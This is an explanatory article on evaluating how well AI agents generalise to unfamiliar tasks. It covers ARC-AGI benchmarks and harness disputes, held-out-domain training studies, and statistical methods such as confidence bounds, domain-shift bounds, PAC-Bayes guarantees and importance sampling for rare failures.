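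The Foundation believes that this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. Part of its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, but the Foundation's prompt did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC material, but it does not show that any private puzzle leaked, or how much the exposure raised the model's score.

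Results from specialised systems also suggest caution, because a system evidently does not need broad abilities to solve a good share of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the full Gato, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition after its developers trained it from scratch.

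One way to check that a task is new to a model is to confirm that it appeared after the model's training data ends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could not have memorised play of that game, but it could have drawn on what people had written about the first Slay the Spire.

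The Foundation took stronger measures for the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of 135 small video games. It published only 25 of them. Another 55 are semi-private. The Foundation uses these to test commercial models over the internet, so there is a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are for its competition, and very few people have access to them. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are also easier than the private ones, which mostly work differently.

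The designers also checked whether the games were different enough from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if the separate solutions took 400 lines each, the joint solution would have to be 400 lines or fewer. The idea is close to Kolmogorov complexity. This check covers only games in the collection. To judge similarity to existing video games, the designers had to rely largely on their own knowledge and judgement.

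### Generated levels

The easiest way to produce many test tasks is to write a program that generates them. Developers train an agent on some of these tasks and test it on others. The difference between its performance on the training tasks and on the test tasks is the generalisation gap.

OpenAI researchers built the game CoinRun in 2018 to test agents on levels they had not trained on. The agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of each level. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and then tested them on new ones. The gap between training and test performance narrowed as the training sets grew, but it was substantial below about 4,000 levels, and a small gap remained at 16,000. Agents can evidently memorise a surprising number of levels before general skill becomes the easier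 way to earn reward.

A year later OpenAI published Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Most of the games needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of them, training scores also rose once the set of levels was large enough, even though a larger set is harder to memorise. These agents were small networks that learned each game from scratch, so the numbers do not apply to current language-model agents. The method still applies, and it is especially useful because testers can repeat it with different numbers of training levels to see whether the gap is still closing.

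The weakness of testing on new levels is that the same program produces both the training and the test levels. In CoinRun the coin was at the far end in both, so even an agent with no gap between its training and test scores might have been heading for the end of the level rather than the coin. In the taxonomy's terms, new levels mainly change the starting states, which still come from the same distribution, while the dynamics and rewards stay the same.

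### Hand-made tasks in a large space

A designer can instead write test tasks by hand and choose them to require particular abilities. DeepMind used both handwritten and generated tasks in XLand, a 3D world in which a program varies the landscape, the objects and the goals. In 2021 it trained agents on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, then tested them on games its researchers had designed by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

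*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA, an agent trained in a later version of XLand that had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. AdA could attempt the same task several times and use what it had learned in earlier attempts. The developers tested it on 30 hand-made tasks that it had not trained on, and 19 people played the same tasks. Over repeated attempts, the agent improved about as quickly as the people did. The developers also found that networks with attention adapted better than a purely recurrent network, which reads its history one step at a time and compresses it into a fixed-size memory.

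Thirty tasks are few enough for developers to watch what the agent does in each. AdA's developers noticed that the agent was biased towards a black cube, or perhaps towards the left, and could not explain why. An average over thousands of generated tasks could easily have hidden this bias. Testers could find out which bias it was by putting the black cube on the right, just as separating the lamp from the mat distinguishes the policies in the corridor example.

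The disadvantage of hand-made tasks is that the average score depends on the designers' taste. It estimates performance on a wider population of tasks only if the designers sampled the tasks from that population. The hand-made XLand tasks also used the same kinds of object, movement and goal as the generated training tasks, but in new combinations.

### Whole domains held out

A more demanding design trains the agent in one domain and tests it in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, and four text environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that fits a request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as taking an apple from a fridge, and SciWorld has similar but harder tasks in a laboratory.

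The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning in one environment for 150 steps and then tested it in the other three. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the success rates over the last four saved versions of each model. The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so it had almost no ability there to lose or retain. To get a usable starting point, they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Training from this starting point gave the following success rates, in per cent, with brackets marking the environment used in training.

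| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

Training in one environment raised success there by 20 to 61 points and lowered it in every other environment. SciWorld performance fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, and to 10.0% after training on the more realistic ALFWorld. The paper's abstract describes Sokoban's smaller loss as stronger generalisation. Training on WebShop lowered SciWorld performance slightly less than either.

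The result is still surprising, because training on ALFWorld harmed SciWorld performance more than training on Sokoban did, even though ALFWorld resembles SciWorld much more closely. ALFWorld performance fell by about two points after training on either SciWorld or Sokoban, so similarity gave no visible advantage there either. These results matter to anyone who chooses training tasks because they resemble the intended use, or who expects an agent to do well on tasks that resemble its training.

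Liu, Guan and colleagues propose that two properties of an environment explain the differences better than realism does. The first is the amount of information in each state, measured by the average number of characters in the text the agent receives. This was 1,572 for ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 for the others. The second is planning complexity, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt. This was 33.9 for WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 for the others. Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which are high or fairly high on both measures, best preserved performance in other environments.

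With only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, and the researchers call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The measure of planning is also crude because it counts a failed attempt as the maximum of 50 steps, so the average partly reflects how often the starting model fails. But the researchers ruled out one simple explanation, that Sokoban did less damage only because the model had learned less from it. They trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the model had gained about 68 points, and this training still did less damage overall than training on ALFWorld or WebShop.

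They also tested the effect of more information by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in about half of the training attempts, such as a remark that the wall was blue or the contents of a shopping page on a monitor. They kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. Total success in the other three environments rose by a relative 7.0% for training on ALFWorld, 33.4% for WebShop and 5.7% for Sokoban. The largest increase came mainly from one result: after WebShop training, the model succeeded in 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks with the added text and 17.0% without it, compared with 21.9% before training. Most of the other success rates were still lower than before training. The experiment supports the claim about information in the state much better than the ranking does, but the researchers did not vary planning complexity in the same way.

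The study also shows how hard it is to hold out a domain completely. The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had already covered three of the four environments, so only Sokoban could be absent from both stages. After WebShop training, the fine-tuned model lost 22.4% of its success rate in ALFWorld, which the fine-tuning had covered, while a version without this fine-tuning lost 58.1%. In Sokoban, which the fine-tuning had not covered, the fine-tuned model lost 36.2% and the other version gained 2.4%. A tester who knew only about the reinforcement learning would have called all these domains new and might have misjudged how the agent copes with new domains.

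The table above gives 30.5% for WebShop after ALFWorld training, but a later comparison in the same paper gives 17.8% for what appears to be the same experiment. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, though ALFWorld is the most damaging training environment for WebShop with either figure.

### Games made to be unfamiliar

The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are hand-made games, each intended to be a new domain. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent has at most five keys, an undo button and cell selection, and the game waits for each move. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

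The designers built the games only from ideas that they expect people to have without special training, such as the idea that objects persist, can collide and can be inside one another. They excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine these with new ones.

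This separates learning from prior knowledge better than most tests do, but not completely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two models from spring 2026, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often mistook a game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. The models were clearly still using knowledge from training, even though the designers had tried to make it useless.

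The recordings also show that an agent can complete a level while misunderstanding the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level left enough room for error that the plan still worked. The model kept the same assumption on the second level and never recovered. On a test made up only of first levels, this attempt would have counted as a complete success.

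### Comparing the agent with people and simple programs

A score on unfamiliar tasks is hard to interpret by itself, because a low score may mean the tasks are impossible and a high score may mean they are trivial. Testers therefore need baselines, which are results from other players on the same tasks.

For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each game without training or instructions. It kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

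The Foundation scores agents by action efficiency. Suppose that h is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a is the number the agent took. The agent's score for the level is then

S = (h / a)²

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the Foundation stops an agent after five times the human number.

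Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15. An agent that completes only the first three levels at human efficiency scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on each of them, it scores 10%. The formula rewards quick learning and prevents an agent from scoring well by trying everything, but it makes the final percentage harder to interpret. A score of 10% could come from inefficient progress in every game or from perfect play in a tenth of them, so the results for individual levels are worth publishing alongside the total.

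The simplest baseline is random play. The Foundation ran random agents for up to a million steps to make sure that they did not complete any level after the first. Where possible, it also used a program to map the states a player could reach and the actions connecting them, and to estimate from this map how often random actions would lead to a win. The limit was one win in 10,000 attempts. Opening levels can be easier. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

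Another useful baseline is the same model before the training in question. In the Meta study, the model's starting score of 18.0% on laboratory work rules out the conclusion that training on Sokoban taught it something about that work. A reader who saw only the results after training could easily conclude that it had, because the model trained on Sokoban did better on laboratory work than the one trained on household tasks.

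### From under 1% to 100%

When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, and the other three scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. Newer models scored much higher within months, which weakens the March results as evidence that such models cannot learn unfamiliar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize attributed the second jump to better reasoning, according to The Decoder, and noted that Opus 5 had solved five games that no earlier model had.

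In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, which came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its history and carries out its actions.

The dispute about harnesses had begun with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. The same model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much output.

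OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but its argument was reasonable because its own products use these settings. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that a standard harness without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. It has since decided to publish results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets every model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter uses the provider's own methods for preserving reasoning and shortening long histories.

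| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for the two newer models come from Faisal's report on the foundation's December announcement. Faisal also gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the Standard harness, the highest score under those conditions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same model at 97.72% without naming the harness, so that score presumably comes from a different setup. Gemini 4 Argon is well behind the two OpenAI models in the first column but within three points of them in the second. Whether the test can still distinguish between leading models therefore depends on the harness.

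To separate the effect of a better model from the effect of the harness, one has to change only one of them at a time. With the Standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 55 points in about two months. With its settings fixed at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other, a difference of 36 points. The often repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% changes both the model and the harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out while admitting that TNW's earlier coverage made the same mistake.

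These two effects do not simply add up, because the value of the harness depends on how the model runs. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

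Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a large one with the Standard harness, although the model did better there with no reasoning effort than with low effort. The harness therefore can't be credited with a fixed share of the score. The model also mattered, although the title of TNW's article could suggest that it contributed little. With OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result needed a much better model as well as a better harness.

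Harnesses also differ in whether they preserve what the model has worked out or supply the strategy. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the other public games. In a variant of one of these other games, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness therefore carried over to one of two games that the researchers had not worked with, although the Foundation concludes that gains from such engineering do not carry over to unseen games. Its success was unpredictable, much like the benefit of Gato's broad training.

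The competition on the fully private games allows this kind of engineering, but entries must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The agent tests hypotheses about a game with short series of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs to files it can consult later. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The winning entry, from another team, scored 72.56%.

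Frieder did not train the system on the test games, and attributes the result to many choices together, including how the system saves memory and how it learned from recordings of earlier runs. The score is evidence about that whole system, including its designer's knowledge of what ARC-AGI-3 games are like. It is not a good reason to expect the underlying model alone to learn unfamiliar software equally well.

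GPT-6 Astra's result is much better evidence of general learning, since ARC Prize gave it no strategies for the games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could complete the games. The model's notes also suggest that it worked out the rules, because in them it invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, their interactions and the next steps of its plan.

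In its account, ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. By September the format had been public for about five months, and the Foundation had warned that developers could raise scores by training on large numbers of generated lookalikes. Such training is less likely to explain a near-perfect score because the private games have different mechanics, but it remains possible. ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. An agent that can learn such a game in a few dozen moves may still have trouble where the same action has different results on different days, or where people disagree about what counts as success.

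The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks are supposed to require new ideas rather than the discovery of rules a designer put there.

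## How many trials a guarantee needs

Once a tester has suitable tasks, they must decide how many times to run the agent on them. A short calculation turns a count of successes into a guarantee about later use if the trials meet two conditions. The trials must be independent, so that the result of one does not make another result more or less likely. They must also come from the conditions of use, as if the tester had picked them at random from everything users will later ask.

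### The bound from a clean record

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability p. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very small if p is large. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This p is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large.

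| Trials without a failure | Exact limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

DeepMind tested AdA, its agent for the XLand world, 50 times per task, which is a lot for this field. Even 50 successes out of 50 on a task would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 6% on that task.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 299 trials in about one test out of 20, so a tester who uses this method on many agents will set the limit too low at most that often. This does not mean that a particular agent's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If nearly all agents of its kind fail 2% of the time, a clean record is more likely to be luck.

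If failures occur, the same guarantee requires more trials. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, a tester needs 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The tester also has to choose the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. If a developer tests 14 versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is about an even chance that at least one will complete 299 trials without a failure.

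### An interval from a robot study

For an agent that fails often, testers usually report a range around the observed success rate. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for two-armed robots in *RoboGene*. To find out which training tasks prepare a robot best, they pretrained one policy on tasks designed by people and others on tasks written by AI systems. They fine-tuned each policy on 50 demonstrations of a new task, then changed the objects, the background, the lighting or the instruction, or added distracting items. They tested each policy in three runs of 20 trials for each of these five changes, for a total of 300 trials per task.

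On a task with grill skewers, the policy pretrained on human-designed tasks succeeded in 42.0% of its 300 trials. The 95% interval ran from 36.6% to 47.7%. The researchers used Wilson's formula, which gives the two ends as

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With large n the terms in z² nearly vanish, leaving the more familiar p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ).

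Without the deliberate changes, a policy trained in the same way succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75%) on this task. The same formula gives an interval from 53% to 89%, which is 36 points wide instead of 11. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many trials, so narrow intervals soon require a lot of time on real robots.

The 42.0% is also an average over five changes that the researchers weighted equally. The rate could be quite different in a workshop where only the lighting changes, and the interval does not account for that difference.

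An interval also doesn't account for trials left out of the count. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular collections of software for training and testing agents. None reported next to the main score how many runs failed to finish, produced an error or were skipped. In many cases the software dropped such runs. Suppose a tester reports 299 clean trials, but the software discarded ten others that crashed. If users would experience a crash as a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to above 5%.

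The definition of success can matter even more. Masters and colleagues scored the same stored results from MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, under two definitions of a pass. The pass rate was 34.2% under one and 13.3% under the other. That difference is almost twice the width of the skewer interval, and running more trials would not reduce it.

### Runs, tasks and training seeds

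An agent's results depend on several factors, and a tester learns only about the factors that the test varies. Repeated runs of one task show how consistent the agent is on it, but the tester has to vary the task to learn about others.

The policy trained on RoboGene's own tasks had success rates of 67%, 48%, 40%, 25% and 21% on the five test tasks, an average of 40.2%. Zhang and colleagues pooled all 1,500 trials and obtained an interval from 37.7% to 42.7%. That is a reasonable estimate for these five tasks, but someone who wants to use the policy on a sixth has a sample of only five tasks. If we treat the five as a random sample of similar tasks and calculate the interval from the spread between them, the interval for the average success rate runs from about 17% to 63%.

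For m tasks with k runs each, the variance of the average score, the square of its standard error, is

σ²(tasks)/m + σ²(runs)/(m·k)

The first term comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and the second from inconsistent results on the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. In the robot study, with 300 runs per task, the second term is already negligible. Its 1,500 trials are about as informative about new tasks as 35 trials, each on a different task. This figure is rough because five tasks are too few to measure the spread between tasks well.

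Suppose an agent succeeds in 300 out of 300 runs on each of ten tasks. Those 3,000 successes put an upper bound of 0.1% on its average failure rate on those ten tasks. But they count as only ten trials for estimating the share of other tasks that the agent always fails, which could be as high as 26%. A tester who has a fixed number of runs and wants to know about new tasks should therefore use as many different tasks as possible, with few runs on each, unless setting up a task takes much more work than running it.

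Comparisons between agents can need fewer tasks. RoboGene's policy beat the one trained on human-designed tasks by 25, 25, 24, 23 and 9 points on the five tasks. Because both policies faced the same tasks, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The interval for the average advantage, calculated from these five differences, runs from about 13 to 30 points. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that RoboGene's policy is the better of the two than of how well either will do on new tasks.

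The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has applied the same distinction to language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes results for 22 models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider range, because the uncertainty interval for the wider range also has to allow for the choice of questions. A correct leaderboard ranking may therefore be poor evidence of how the models would rank on a new set of questions.

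NIST's researchers also fitted a statistical model that gives every language model an ability and every question a difficulty. This often produces narrower intervals from the same data, but it requires more assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine. The statistical model can also separate inconsistency between questions from inconsistency between attempts at the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on the tables varied more between questions but less between repeated attempts at the same question. Someone who wants to avoid failures on the tables can look for the hard questions and avoid giving them to the language model. That works less well for the fallacies, where a language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

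Results also vary with the random seed used in training, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with 50 copies of one image classifier. A company that tests one trained agent and releases exactly that agent can ignore this variation. But if it retrains the agent, even with the same data and settings, the old trials are no longer direct evidence about the new one. Anyone who claims that a training method produces reliable agents has to train and test several of them.

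### Humanity's First Exam

Most benchmarks give a model credit for answering a question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures how consistently models answer easy questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related ones. It covers single answers rather than agents that act over many steps.

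Pass@1 is the success rate on one attempt. The strictest of the paper's measures, family pass⁴, counts a family as solved only if the model answers all four questions correctly in each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1. On family pass⁴ they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among the 12 models in the paper's main comparison, the lowest score was 18.6%.

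These numbers also show that the best models' errors are concentrated in a minority of families rather than independent across attempts. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time, regardless of the question, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time (52% at a 96% chance, 72% at 98%). The best models did much better than this on family pass⁴. They also solved every family when one success in repeated attempts was enough, so they are evidently unreliable on some questions rather than unable to answer them.

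Because errors cluster by family, a confidence interval should be calculated over families rather than individual questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers used a family-clustered bootstrap. A program draws 136 families at random from the 136 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the scores gives the interval. For the best score, 92.4%, a rough calculation that treats the 136 families as independent gives an interval from about 87% to 96%. Counting the 544 questions as separate trials would make the result look more precise than it is.

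The 92.4% score does not measure a model's reliability on easy questions in general, even if its interval is correct. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This is a sensible way to keep the test from being too easy, but it excludes the many questions that all five models always answered correctly. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer and writes that it still gets roughly one easy question in thirteen wrong. That figure actually refers to families that require 16 correct answers and were built from questions selected because an earlier model had got them wrong. The error rate per answer on an ordinary user's easy questions is probably far lower. The test is better suited to comparing models and finding weak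 points, such as vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

### When use differs from the test

Suppose 299 clean trials have limited an agent's failure rate to 1%, but 5% of its work in use is of a kind that never occurred in the test. In the worst case, the agent fails at all of it. The limit on its overall failure rate is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 6%. More trials of the old kind hardly help. With infinitely many clean trials, the limit would still be 5%. To keep it at 2% with the original 299 trials, the tester would have to know that at most about 1% of use is of an untested kind.

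The general version of this calculation uses total variation distance. If P is the distribution of situations in the test and Q the distribution in use, TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of situations. The failure rates R satisfy

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + TV(P, Q)

As before, the worst case is that the agent fails in all the extra cases that use contains and succeeds in all those that it lacks. The bound assumes that only the frequencies of situations change, and that the chance of failure in each situation stays the same. If, for example, the floor has become slippery and the description of a situation does not include the floor, this assumption is false and the bound does not apply.

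The worst case can be very pessimistic. Suppose a household robot has half its trials by day and half at dusk, and fails in 1% of them overall, but 80% of its use will be at dusk. The distance is 0.3, so the bound allows a failure rate of 31%. If the tester recorded no failures by day and a 2% failure rate at dusk, weighting these rates by use gives a much better estimate of 0.8 × 2%, or 1.6%. This estimate requires enough trials in each condition, and the dusk trials have to resemble the dusk conditions the robot will meet in use.

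For most general agents, nobody can measure TV(P, Q). Two large collections of camera images will usually share no identical image, even if they come from the same room, so a direct comparison would give the largest possible distance. A useful estimate requires assumptions about which images count as similar. It also requires a sample of the situations the agent meets in use, which may not exist before the agent is released.

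In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a finer bound for classifiers with two possible answers. It considers only differences that matter to the set of classifiers H from which the learning method can choose:

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The term ½ d is the largest difference, for any pair of classifiers in H, between how often they disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single classifier in H can have.

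A tester can measure R(P) with ordinary trials. If H is simple enough, the tester can also estimate d from samples from the test and from use, without knowing the correct answers. The main obstacle is estimating λ, which requires correct answers from use. A tester who had plenty of those could measure R(Q) directly and wouldn't need the bound. In practice, people assume λ is small because they believe one classifier can do well in both settings.

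The bound doesn't help in the corridor with the lamp and the mat. Following the lamp and following the mat lead to the same door throughout training, but always to different doors once the lamp and mat are apart, so ½ d is 1 and the bound allows a failure rate of 100%. The bound is therefore weakest under underspecification, where testers would most like to have one.

### Guarantees for policies in new environments

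A tester who can sample environments has another option. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021), extended a family of bounds from learning theory to robots. Their method learns a distribution W over policies, from which the robot draws one. Before training, the designer chooses a starting distribution W₀. If training uses N environments drawn independently from the same source as the environments of use, then with probability at least 1 − δ

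C(W) ≤ Ĉ(W) + √[ (KL(W‖W₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

Here Ĉ is the average cost in the training environments and C is the expected cost in new ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If failure has a cost of 1 and success a cost of 0, C is the failure rate. KL measures how far training has moved the distribution from W₀. The bound is closely related to the one Wilson uses to explain generalisation. But each example is now a whole environment, so the bound covers all the consequences of the robot's actions there.

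With 1,000 environments, 95% confidence and a KL of 10, the margin is about 9 percentage points. With a KL of 1,000 it is about 71 points, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. The KL tends to be large when a large network learns a great deal after W₀ is fixed, but it can be much smaller if the designer starts from a pretrained network and changes it only a little.

Majumdar and colleagues demonstrated the method on obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and on a small drone that flew between obstacles in a real room. Some of the policies were neural networks that took depth images as input. The method therefore works beyond toy problems, though each system did only one job. Where new environments are available for testing, counting failures is often better. A thousand trials without a failure in new environments put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, whatever the size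 of the network. The PAC-Bayes bound is useful when environments are scarce, because the same environments can be used for both training and the guarantee. Neither guarantee applies if the agent is used in environments from a different source.

### Certificates

In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) try to judge every step of an attempt rather than only its result. Their tasks come in ordered families. In one family, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and each new task shifts the car's starting point by the same distance.

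A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state of the environment in each task. The number must be at least zero in safe states along a set of demonstrations and negative in unsafe states. It must also fall by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the goal. Further conditions link one task to the next. If the number starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step, the demonstration must reach the goal within 20 steps, because the number cannot fall below zero. The demonstration also cannot pass through an unsafe state, because the number would be negative there.

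This proof covers the demonstrations that meet the conditions, but not a new agent on a new task. To assess a new agent, the researchers train a small neural network to act as the certificate, run the agent on unseen tasks and count the steps at which it breaks the conditions. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks, which is evidence of a correlation, not a guarantee. Training penalises the network for breaking the conditions but does not prove that the network satisfies them everywhere.

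The method also needs a planner that can produce good demonstrations, and an environment in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The researchers tried it on simulated cars and robot arms, with four or five training tasks and six or 15 unseen ones. The agent has to attempt the unseen tasks anyway, so the tester can see whether it succeeded without the certificate. The certificate adds an indication of where an attempt started to go wrong, which can help a developer repair the agent. Subramanian and colleagues mention this use, and it seems a stronger reason to adopt the method than their claim that it measures generalisation.

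### Estimating rare failures

Counting failures becomes impractical when they are very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers in the United States. This is the 3/n rule applied to the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

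Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by making dangerous situations more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ fᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the agent fails in situation xᵢ and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of the situation in use and Q, here, its probability in the test. Suppose one trip in 1,000 has thick fog, and a tester simulates 500 trips with fog and 500 without. If the car fails 20 times in fog and never otherwise, each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 20 × 0.002/1,000, one failure in 25,000 trips. An ordinary test of 1,000 trips would most likely have found none.

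The saving depends on knowing which conditions make the car fail. If the car also fails when the sun is low, but the simulator never produces a low sun, the estimate leaves out these failures and still looks just as precise. The tester also has to know how often the car meets fog in use, and the simulator has to reproduce how the car behaves in it.

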